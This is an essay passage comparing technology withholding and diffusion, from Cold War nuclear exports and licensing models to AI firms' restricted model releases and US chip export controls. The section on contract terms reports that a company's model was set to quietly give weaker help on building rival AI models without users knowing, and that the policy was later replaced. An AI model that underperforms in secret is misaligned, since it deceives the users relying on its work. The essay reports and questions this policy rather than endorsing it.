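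Bhabha handled the superpowers in the same way. In July 1955, while the Americans were arranging to build a research reactor near Bombay, he accepted an invitation to Moscow. Afterwards, Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny that they had a deal with the Soviet Union. Each superpower wanted the business partly for security reasons, because it feared that the other would do too little to stop an Indian bomb.

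India acquired a Canadian research reactor called CIRUS, ten tons of American heavy water to run it, American power stations, and a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. An American firm, Vitro International, helped design the plant and apparently needed no export licence. India refused international inspection of the facilities it imported and accepted only looser arrangements with individual suppliers. It produced its first plutonium in 1964. In May 1974 it used plutonium from the Canadian reactor to set off a nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful.

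India wanted a bomb mainly because China had tested one in 1964, and it got the means to build one from the market. Gheorghe does not argue that the technology made India want a bomb.

### Brazil, Pakistan and the suppliers' rules

India's test came as several suppliers were preparing to sell the most dangerous nuclear equipment. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing plants. American firms had hoped to sell Brazil the reactors, but the American government would not let them offer the other plants. Including those plants helped West Germany win the order.

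The United States objected strongly to the contract. West Germany refused to cancel it but accepted stricter safeguards. Brazil finished only one of the reactors. The German enrichment process, which forced gas through tiny curved nozzles, never became commercial. Meanwhile, the Brazilian navy secretly developed its own centrifuges.

France had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. It gave up the Pakistani contract in 1978 under American pressure. By then, Pakistan had Khan's centrifuge designs, which gave it another way to make a bomb. South Korea had fewer alternatives. The United States threatened to withhold financing for reactors it had already sold there, and Canada threatened to withhold its own financing. Seoul began to back down in January 1976. France had agreed to withdraw its offer if someone compensated it for the lost sale, which is some evidence that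 it wanted the money.

In all these cases, a supplier that refused to sell could expect a competitor to take the order. From 1975 the main suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met privately in London to agree on common rules, and these meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France and West Germany resisted joining until both superpowers pressured them. The guidelines of January 1976 asked members to hold back from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries without them, and to require inspections if they did sell. Members could still compete to sell reactors, as long as the sales came with safeguards.

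A supplier that restricts its exports loses much less business if its competitors do the same. The United States tightened its rules without waiting for the other suppliers. Congress was uneasy about the Indian test and, as the security organisation NTI notes, about plans to sign nuclear agreements with Israel and Egypt only months later. In 1978 it passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made exports conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, including those the buyer had built itself. The other suppliers did not adopt that rule until 1992, so for fourteen years American firms had to ask more of their customers than some of their competitors did.

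### Did civilian help lead to weapons?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Trained people and equipment make a bomb cheaper to build, and therefore more tempting to a government that feels threatened.

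However, an agreement is only a rough measure of what a country received. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began to build a power reactor. A country's interest in a bomb may also have come before its agreement, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign up for civilian help.

Miller counted power reactors instead, for 1954 to 2000. A country with a reactor in operation or under construction had a 0.51 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year, compared with 0.20 percent for a country without one. But the 0.51 percent represents only about four programmes, and industrial countries are more likely to have both reactors and the ability to build bombs. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were about 40 percent higher for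 countries with a nuclear energy programme, a difference that could easily be chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Of the countries that sought a bomb after 1954, four of the nine with energy programmes got one, as did three of the eight without.

Miller thinks politics offsets the technical advantage. A power programme brings foreign suppliers and inspectors into a country and gives intelligence agencies something to watch. It also makes sanctions more painful, because many countries with reactors rely on imported fuel. In 2017, thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors. Iraq had no power programme and avoided this scrutiny. In 1983 the CIA found no weapons programme there and thought Iraq would need a large imported reactor to get a bomb, but Iraq went on to pursue enrichment in secret.

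Miller acknowledges that his test could miss a moderate effect because there are so few weapons programmes to study. But the two results are less contradictory than they look. The agreements Fuhrmann studied include a lot of training and research, which a recipient keeps for good, while the power reactors Miller studied mostly run on fuel that someone else must keep supplying. It seems quite possible that sharing knowledge raises the risk of proliferation and that selling a reactor dependent on outside fuel hardly does.

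### Competition among suppliers

In Gheorghe's account, when many suppliers compete, a buyer can ask for a lower price, better equipment and weaker conditions, and a supplier that insists on strict inspections risks losing the order. Great powers would like to stop this by organising the suppliers into a cartel, but that requires them to cooperate. Gheorghe therefore expects nuclear weapons to spread fastest when great powers are numerous or bitterly opposed, and slowest when a single power dominates.

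To test the theory, Gheorghe used records from twenty archives and sources in eight languages to identify the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. She compared the trade in these facilities with the spread of nuclear weapons from 1945 to 2014, and studied India, South Korea and Romania in detail. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when superpower rivalry was intense and the market mostly unregulated. Only two did between 1975 and 1990, after the superpowers had started to cooperate on exports. Between 1991 and 2014, North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave them up. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after the Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed.

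The drop from seven new nuclear states to two exaggerates the slowdown, because three of the seven (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) had tested bombs by 1952, before there was much of a market. Without them, four states got the bomb from 1953 to 1974, or one every five and a half years, compared with one every eight years from 1975 to 1990. The fall in sales of sensitive plants is better evidence because it shows the market itself changing.

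*Article Review 136* (Early 2020) offers two other explanations for the trend. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon-free zones and later rules may have reduced the number of states seeking bombs, regardless of the balance of power. Suppliers may also have learned from India's test which technologies were unsafe to share. If so, they may never again be as careless as they were in the 1950s, even if relations between the great powers worsen.

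How much of this was a market is also debatable. Canadian records describe CIRUS as part of an aid programme. Gheorghe lists China among the states whose weapons programmes the nuclear market helped, but Kroenig sees the Soviet Union's help to China as mainly strategic. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* likewise found that countries used civilian nuclear deals to strengthen relationships they valued. Suppliers can loosen their conditions to compete for influence, just as they can to compete for money.

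Gheorghe's theory predicts that proliferation will increase as power spreads among more countries, and Early thinks the next decade or two could show whether she is right. American exporters no longer dominate the nuclear trade, and Brennan (2025) argues in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership* that the United States is losing its influence over the rules as a result. A former head of the State Department's nonproliferation bureau recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that Saudi Arabia repeatedly refused to renounce making its own bomb-usable material. The United States and Saudi Arabia nevertheless announced a nuclear cooperation agreement on 22 July 2026, according to the Center for the National Interest's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation in an Era of Strategic Competition*. The agreement still has to go through Congress.

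### Fuel, reactors and know-how

This history gives the withholding thesis some support where nuclear technology was sold as a service. As long as the United States sold fuel, it had both commercial and security reasons to keep centrifuges secret, and customers with a dependable supply had less reason to build their own plants. The United States dominated fuel sales outside the Soviet bloc for roughly two decades, while its monopoly on the bomb lasted four years. But its position in the fuel market depended on customers trusting it to deliver, and it damaged that trust when it refused new contracts in 1974.

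The diffusion thesis fits reactors much better. Suppliers competed to sell them, offered loans and easy terms, and spread them to some thirty countries. Most of those countries never sought a bomb, so weapons did not spread as widely as reactors. A country whose reactor is under inspection and runs on imported fuel is still far from having a bomb.

The ability to make bomb material is harder to assign to either thesis, because profit gave established suppliers and newcomers opposite incentives. The United States had a fuel business to protect and wanted centrifuges kept secret. The Europeans wanted a share of that business and developed their own centrifuges, and West Germany and France offered sensitive plants to win orders. Up to 1975 the newcomers were gaining ground, as the diffusion thesis predicts. The trade slowed after that because two rival superpowers, for the sake of security,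 imposed an agreement among governments on reluctant sellers. Urenco also guarded its designs once it was established.

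## Why would a firm withhold something it could sell?

Like Urenco, AI companies can sell a service while guarding the technology behind it. But they sometimes refuse to sell even the service, or sell it only to customers they choose.

A company with a new model can sell access to anyone, sell it only to selected customers, or keep the model for its own staff. It can also publish the weights for free, which sometimes makes commercial sense.

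### What a seller gains and loses

Economists have studied a similar decision in patent licensing, where the owner of a technology lets another company use it for a fee. *Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1999) explains the decision with two effects. The revenue effect is the part of the licensee's profit that the owner collects in fees. The rent dissipation effect is the profit the owner loses to the new competitor it has created.

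Whether licensing pays depends on how many firms are already competing. Let π(N) be the profit of a typical firm when there are N of them. If an owner can collect all of the licensee's profit, a licence changes its income from π(N) to 2π(N + 1), so it should license when

*2π(N + 1) > π(N)*

In the textbook model in which identical firms each decide how much to produce, each firm earns less as the number of firms, N, grows. For illustration, a monopolist earns 36, two firms earn 16 each, three earn 9 each, and four earn about 5.8 each. A monopolist that licenses its technology to one rival earns 16 from its own sales and 16 in fees. That total of 32 is less than the 36 it earns alone, so it keeps the technology to itself.

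Now suppose two firms own rival versions of the technology, and each earns 16 if neither licenses. If one sells a licence, it gets 9 + 9 = 18, while the other falls to 9. The second firm then does better by licensing too, because twice 5.8 is more than 9. Both end up with about 11.5, less than if neither had licensed.

So a lone owner withholds, while competing owners sell even though they would be richer if they all stopped. This partly explains why the withholding thesis and the diffusion thesis can both sound right about AI. A company well ahead of everyone else is in nearly the same position as the monopolist, but it may want to sell a year later when two others have caught up.

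How much business the owner loses to a new licensee also depends on how similar the competing products are. The licensee takes business from every producer if the products are much alike, but mostly from the owner if the owner's product is distinctive. Arora and Fosfuri also expect large established producers to license less than research laboratories, which have no sales of their own to lose. Fosfuri (2006) later used the same two effects to explain how much large firms license.

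A firm can gain or lose large sums by licensing its technology. Texas Instruments collected over $1.8 billion in royalties between 1986 and 1993, about equal to its net income over that period. Union Carbide licensed its process for making plastics so freely that critics accused it of hurting its own profits and the whole industry's. *I Never Promised You a Rose Garden*, a study of licensing contracts, found that firms that licensed valuable technology tended to gain market share more slowly, and that they asked for stricter payment terms to make up for it.

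Selling answers from an AI model should create fewer competitors than licensing does, but it still creates some, since customers may train their own models on the answers or use the model to do AI research.

### Who collects the profit from an invention

Inventors often earn little from their inventions while customers and imitators do well. *Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) explained that when copying is easy, the profit may go to whoever owns the "complementary assets", such as the factories or sales networks that turn an invention into a product. According to *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, which sets out the same framework, how much of the profit an innovator can keep depends mainly on technology and law, as Romer's excludability does.

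In AI, the complementary assets include data centres and the software that people work in all day. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argues that open models, mostly Chinese, may turn AI models into a cheap commodity. The leading developers would then have to earn their profits from their own products. That would put them in competition with software companies that currently buy their models, so a sale can strengthen a competitor even if nobody copies anything. The essay predicts that Anthropic will offer more of its own products and begin to restrict outside developers' access to its models.

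Some older evidence supports that prediction. *Patent Protection, Complementary Assets, and Firms' Incentives for Technology Licensing* used a 1994 survey of industrial research in the United States and found that better patent protection made firms more likely to license, but only if they lacked the specialised assets needed to bring the technology to market. A firm that has those assets can use the stronger protection to sell the product itself.

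However, no AI company can own everything its models are useful for. Teece (2018) points out in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* that a technology used in many industries has too many complements for its inventor to own. An AI company may sell a coding tool that competes with its customers' products, but it probably won't run hospitals, so hospitals can keep buying its models without becoming its rivals.

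### An illustrative choice between revenue and lead

The licensing model doesn't account for time, but an AI company's advantage may last only months. Suppose a company with a new AI model faces the choices below. All the figures are invented for illustration. The last three columns show the net gain (revenue minus the value of the lead lost) for three different values of a month of lead.

| Choice | Revenue | Lead lost | Month worth $200m | Month worth $500m | Month worth $1.2bn |
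|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | $2bn | 4 months | $1.2bn | 0 | −$2.8bn |
| Selective sale | $1bn | 1 month | $0.8bn | $0.5bn | −$0.2bn |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from selective to open sale earns the company another $1 billion but shortens its lead by another three months, so open sale is best while a month of lead is worth less than about $333 million. Above that, selective sale is best until a month is worth $1 billion, because selective sale earns $1 billion and gives up one month. If a month is worth more than $1 billion, the company should keep the model to itself.

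A larger market does not by itself change whether a firm sells or withholds a technology. If the revenues and the value of a month of lead all double, the company makes the same choice. The withholding thesis concludes from the size of the profits that firms will guard the technology, but this follows only if the value of a lead grows faster than the revenue from selling. That could happen in AI if a better model helps its owner build the next one, because each month of lead would then help extend the lead.

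The month's value here is only its value to the company, and leaves out any effect on its country's position against rivals.

A company may also limit sales because it has too few chips. Suppose that serving everyone would force it to turn away $1.2 billion of other business, while serving a few customers would displace none. Open sale then brings in a net $0.8 billion, and selective sale is better even if the lead is worth nothing. The company might also limit sales because it fears lawsuits or serious harm from misuse of the model. An outsider who sees a company limiting its sales therefore can't conclude that it is protecting a lead.

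### Contract terms and regional bans

Anthropic has explained its restrictions, but it also markets itself on safety, so its explanations need checking against its conduct. Its terms of service forbid customers to use its Claude models to develop competing ones. It added a further restriction when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, disclosed that the model would give less effective help with building frontier language models and that users would not be able to see when this was happening. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The policy was controversial, and Anthropic soon replaced it. Fable now passes such requests to an older model and tells the user.

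The system card gave a safety reason, that other developers might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. The obvious commercial reason would be to slow competitors. Scarce chips can't explain much, because the restriction affects only 0.03 percent of traffic and deliberately worse answers still use chips. Nor does legal caution, since secretly giving paying customers worse answers seems more likely to start a lawsuit than to prevent one.

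The two remaining motives, safety and commerce, would lead to the same rule. If Anthropic let a competitor with strong safeguards use Claude to build its models, that would suggest a safety motive, since the exception might be consistent with safety but would go against Anthropic's commercial interest. The retreat is easier to explain, because customers need to trust a product they build on, and this limited how far Anthropic could go in guarding its lead.

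Regional bans shut out many customers who could never build a rival model. A company might still ban a whole region, partly because it can't easily tell a competitor's account from anyone else's. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* quotes Anthropic's complaint that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking both its terms of service and its regional limits.

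The prospect of regulation is another reason. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that future rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China. A company that expects to lose a market gives up less by leaving early, and less still when chips are short, because it can use them to serve other customers. Anthropic also has a political reason, as it has written that the United States and its allies must stay decisively ahead in AI. Any of the four motives could lead a firm to withhold, so we can't tell from the ban alone which of them was necessary.

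### Project Glasswing

The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview was a large selective sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to look for flaws in important software. More than forty other organisations got access. The company offered up to $100 million of free use, then planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). It did not plan to make the model generally available.

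Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because attackers could use the model as easily as defenders could. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic argued that similar abilities would soon spread, so defenders should have a head start. Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed in the blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

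Stratechery also supported using the model to fix flaws first, but pointed out how well the limits suited Anthropic's business. The company was short of chips, and users were already complaining that it had made Claude worse. Selling Mythos only to large companies kept subscribers on flat-rate plans from using it heavily at no extra charge. It also made the model harder to distil, which helped keep prices up. The newsletter added that the limits could reduce competition for chips, because companies that rent them to run open models will bid less if those models are less capable.

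The free use is hard to explain on purely commercial grounds. A firm trying to save chips or earn money would not normally give away $100 million in credits, although the credits cost Anthropic less than their list price and introduced big customers to the product.

Later events help a little to distinguish the motives. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company wrote that a general release would need very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed. A week later it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public. That timing is hard to reconcile with safety as the only consideration, or with a plan to protect the company's lead by keeping the model from distillers, who can learn a good deal from Fable. Legal risk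 was real, since a government directive that month forced Anthropic to suspend both Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.

The restriction that remains looks more like a safety measure. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the publicly available Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable blocks or limits work in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos. Anthropic sells the model's general abilities to everyone through Fable, which a company trying to hide them would not do. The price of Mythos has also fallen by about two-thirds since Mythos Preview, to $8 and $40 per million tokens. Cheaper or more plentiful chips or a more efficient model could explain the drop.

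So safety best explains what Anthropic still withholds, but chips and prices may have contributed as much as safety to the two-month delay in the spring. Estimating how much each factor mattered in the April decision would require knowing how many customers Anthropic could have served at the time.

### Models kept inside the company

AI companies also use models that they don't sell. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described one called "Model 2". According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. The earlier models Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 scored 54.8 and 50.3 percent. On a broad index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of ordinary progress.

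Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic gave Model 2 few general skills because it wanted the model for internal work. If so, there may have been no attractive product to withhold. The commentary also suggests that the model may have been too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may have worried about speeding up other developers.

A firm may gain more from using a model that is good at AI research than from selling it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI do AI research and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The illustrative example assumed that the owner made no use of a withheld model. Suppose instead that internal use adds one month to the firm's lead. Withholding then becomes the best choice once a month of lead is worth $500 million, half the earlier figure.

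When chips are scarce, a company has to choose between using a model for research and selling it, because a chip serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. The shortage of chips and the commercial value of a lead are therefore hard to treat as separate motives for keeping a model internal.

The gap between internal and public models seems large enough to matter. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises one estimate of the company's rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier rate. But any new model stays internal for some time while staff test it. An internal model is stronger evidence of deliberate withholding if it stays internal long after passing its safety tests, and a single score in a risk report doesn't show whether it has.

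### Redacted evidence

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to internal data so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

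Anthropic said it withheld this evidence to protect its lead. It gave up no revenue by doing so, because nobody was going to buy the evidence. In the illustrative example, a company that loses no revenue by withholding does so whenever a month of lead has any value. The redactions therefore show that Anthropic puts some value on its lead, but give little indication of how much. Chips were not a factor, because publishing a table uses none.

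Anthropic's safety and commercial motives are again hard to separate, because it regards faster progress by other developers as both a risk and a loss. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information".

The published findings count against another suspicion, that the company was hiding bad news, perhaps because of its planned share sale and the legal duties that come with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the models of mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This unflattering judgement appeared even though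 Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from that review too. METR also had the right to disclose whether material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

The redactions did deprive outsiders of useful information. Mowshowitz notes that they covered the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning whatever might stop AI research from speeding up further. Both a competitor and a legislator deciding whether to act would want to read that analysis. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

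### What competition does to a firm that withholds

A withheld model loses its value when a competitor sells something as good. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. If that is right, a company that waited a year to sell would lose both that year's revenue and its lead over competitors.

A firm may need the revenue too soon to withhold the technology. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. Investors will supply some of the difference only if they expect customers to supply the rest. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic will not slow its development unless the whole industry does. This resembles the licensing example with two owners, in which each firm sells because the other will.

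Selling can even lengthen a lead. Stratechery cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 subscription buys $8,000 worth of Claude at list prices, or $14,000 worth of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The newsletter suggests that firms offer such discounts partly because real use yields data for improving the next model. The benefit is uncertain, and Anthropic has promised not to train on the data it began to keep with Fable. Suppose, though, that open sale in the illustrative example shortens the lead by four months and the firm regains two of them by using the data. Open sale would then be best as long as a month of lead was worth less than $1 billion, and there would be no range in which selective sale was best.

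Some companies profit by giving model weights away, as Meta did with Llama. Meta earns its money from advertising and has no cloud business, so a free model takes little from its sales. Free models hurt companies that charge for access, because those companies have to lower their prices. In April 2026 Stratechery urged Meta to also release the weights of Muse, its new family of models. It argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic earned less from businesses, they would find it harder to spend scarce chips on consumers, and Meta could win those consumers.

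Teece's argument also implies that a company that owns the complementary assets wants the invention to be cheap. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that businesses should be able to switch general models without losing what their own systems have learned. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing to those businesses, so it would do well if they could.

Stratechery argues that Meta should open Muse, but doesn't show that Meta would profit from doing so. The incentive to release a model's weights is probably strongest for a developer that trails the leaders. It has little lead to protect, few customers will pay a premium for its model, and free weights can weaken the companies ahead of it.

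## Why would a government give up export revenue, and when does it decide to sell?

A government deciding whether to allow a sale has to weigh the chance that the sale will strengthen a rival's armed forces or economy against the revenue and influence over the buyer that the country may lose by refusing.

### A rule for refusing a sale

The government's choice depends on five quantities:

- *H* is the security harm if the buyer gets the full benefit of the technology.
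- *E* is the harm from the rival's economic catch-up.
- *a* is the share of the benefit that the buyer could get elsewhere, from 0 to 1.
- *R* is the revenue from the sale.
- *D* is the leverage gained from the buyer's dependence.

The government refuses when

*(1 − a)(H + E) > R + D*

The left side is the harm that refusing to sell would prevent. If the buyer could get 60 percent of the benefit from another supplier or its own factories, refusing to sell would prevent only 40 percent of the harm.

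For a warhead, export revenue (R) is near zero and the harm to the seller's security (H) is usually very large, so the state refuses to sell. France's help to Israel also fits the rule, because H was small for France and perhaps negative.

The three cases below are invented for illustration. In all of them R = 3, D = 2 and H = 4.

| Case | E | a | Harm prevented by refusing | Revenue plus leverage | Decision |
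|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military harm only | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 5 | Sell |
| Economic catch-up also matters | 4 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 5 | Refuse |
| The buyer has better alternatives | 4 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 5 | Sell |

In the first case, the state would sell even if the buyer had no alternative, because the full military harm (4) is less than the state's gain (5). If a is 0.2, the state refuses to sell once E exceeds 2.25. If E is 4, it sells again once a exceeds 0.375.

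A profitable technology brings in revenue and makes buyers dependent, which favours selling, but it also helps the rival's economy catch up, which favours refusing. As with a firm's choice, a bigger market doesn't by itself determine whether the government sells. If R and E both grow very large while H and D stay the same, the decision depends on whether (1 − a)E is greater than R. The withholding thesis therefore holds only if the rival's catch-up is costly to the seller and the rival's alternatives are poor.

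The five quantities also affect one another. A buyer with good alternatives is hard to threaten, so *D* tends to fall as *a* rises. A refusal can also give the buyer a reason to develop a substitute, which would later raise *a*.

### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and equipment for making them (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Its stated aim was mainly military. It said China was using such chips to develop advanced weapons and speed up military decisions, and also for surveillance that violated human rights.

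China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization, and *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* sets out both sides' positions. The United States invoked the security exceptions in trade rules, citing China's military modernisation. China argued that the United States wanted to hold back other countries' science and technology and preserve its own advantage. In the model's terms, the United States defended the controls by pointing to H, while China accused it of acting on E.

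E probably did play a part. Three weeks before the controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. But the two motives are hard to separate when the same chip can train both commercial and military models.

It is also debatable whether a rival's economic progress is itself a harm. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* models trade and growth, and finds that the American government has no motive for export controls if it cares only about what its citizens can consume, but does have one if it also values national security. On this view, E is largely a slower kind of security harm, because a richer rival can later afford stronger forces.

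Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits by designing chips for China that fell just below them. The bureau tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. It was much weaker at training models than Nvidia's best chips but quite good at running models. Each new design recovered some revenue for Nvidia and gave Chinese developers a better chip than they could easily get at home.

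### The diffusion rule and export promotion

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world through the AI diffusion rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted safety and security conditions. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes worldwide licence requirements for the most advanced chips and controls on the weights of closed AI models. A small group of close allies was largely exempt, and most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could buy.

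The rule was partly an attempt to lower a. If a Chinese company can get American chips through a third country, refusing to sell to China directly prevents little harm. But most of the countries it limited were not rivals, so the United States stood to lose revenue and influence where a sale did little harm unless the buyer passed the chips on.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements took effect, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule burdened companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class. In July President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, models and software. The administration hoped that countries that built their AI industries on American technology would not turn to China. This policy puts a high value on D and is easiest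 to justify for buyers who pose little threat themselves.

Chinese companies still cannot freely buy chips through their foreign branches, even though the diffusion rule has been dropped. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that sellers still need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this requirement to November 2023, before the diffusion rule existed, and warns exporters against relying on the buyer's physical location.

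### Reversals on the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to a trade deal covering rare-earth magnets, which American industry buys from China. This suggests that a buyer may retaliate against restrictions by withholding something the seller needs, a risk that the simple model leaves out.

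In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. He did not extend this permission to Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the new policy into practice in January 2026. The bureau had previously presumed it would deny licences for chips like the H200, but now reviewed each application on its merits, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, that the Chinese buyers screened their own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested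 the chips.

On 19 November 2026, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Nvidia had permission to sell 75,000 each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that all four companies the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

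Those figures are for approved sales, not deliveries. EconoTimes reports that the records, dated 11 May, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped", and that Nvidia has said it stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences. The approvals still show what the government was willing to allow. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

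The payments gave the government a direct share of R, but the amount was small relative to total federal revenue, which exceeds $5 trillion a year. If the approved chips cost $25,000 each, an illustrative price, they would bring in about $22 billion, and the government's 25 percent would be $5.5 billion. The sales matter far more to Nvidia and AMD, though their gain depends on how scarce chips are. When a chipmaker can sell everything it produces, it could sell the chips bound for China elsewhere at a similar price, so the country gives up little revenue by blocking the exports. The condition about American customers suggests that officials were concerned about sales to China displacing other sales.

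It is hard to tell which quantity in the model changed between 2022 and 2025. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and Chinese chips had improved, so refusing to sell it prevented less harm than before. But a new administration that cared more about revenue and bargaining had also taken office. Nobody can observe the weights a government gives to H and E, so the model is consistent with several explanations of the reversals and could not have predicted them.

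### Does selling keep a rival dependent?

Lutnick defended the H20 decision by saying that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The argument has some technical basis, because developers write their programs with Nvidia's software, and moving to another company's chips takes time and money. If they stay with Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei have fewer customers, less revenue and less experience. American firms can also spend their profits from China on research.

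Opponents reply that the chips are what Chinese AI developers most lack. With more of them, Chinese companies can train better models, sell AI services abroad and supply the Chinese armed forces. China's government also wants its own chip industry whatever the United States does, so sales may not delay that industry much.

The numbers from the second case help show when selling to keep a buyer dependent makes sense. A sale earns the state 5 but causes harm of 8, for a total of −3. If the state refuses, it earns nothing and the buyer still gets the share a of the benefit elsewhere, so the total is −1.6 when a is 0.2 and −4.8 when a is 0.6. Suppose that refusing this year leads the buyer to develop a substitute, which raises a to 0.6 next year, while selling keeps a at 0.2.

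| This year, then next year | Total if H stays at 4 | Total if H rises to 8 next year |
|---|---|---|
| Sell, then refuse | −4.6 | −5.4 |
| Refuse, then sell | −4.6 | −8.6 |
| Sell both times | −6.0 | −10.0 |
| Refuse both times | −6.4 | −8.8 |

If H stays the same, it makes no difference whether the state sells first or refuses first. Selling first is much better if the state expects a crisis next year and is prepared to cut the buyer off when it comes. A state that sells to keep a rival dependent but never stops selling does badly in both cases.

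The example favours selling in one important way by assuming that this year's sale doesn't help the buyer next year. That is nearly true of reactor fuel, which a power station uses up, but chips can run for years after the last delivery. A Chinese company that has installed 75,000 H200s would keep them if American sales stopped.

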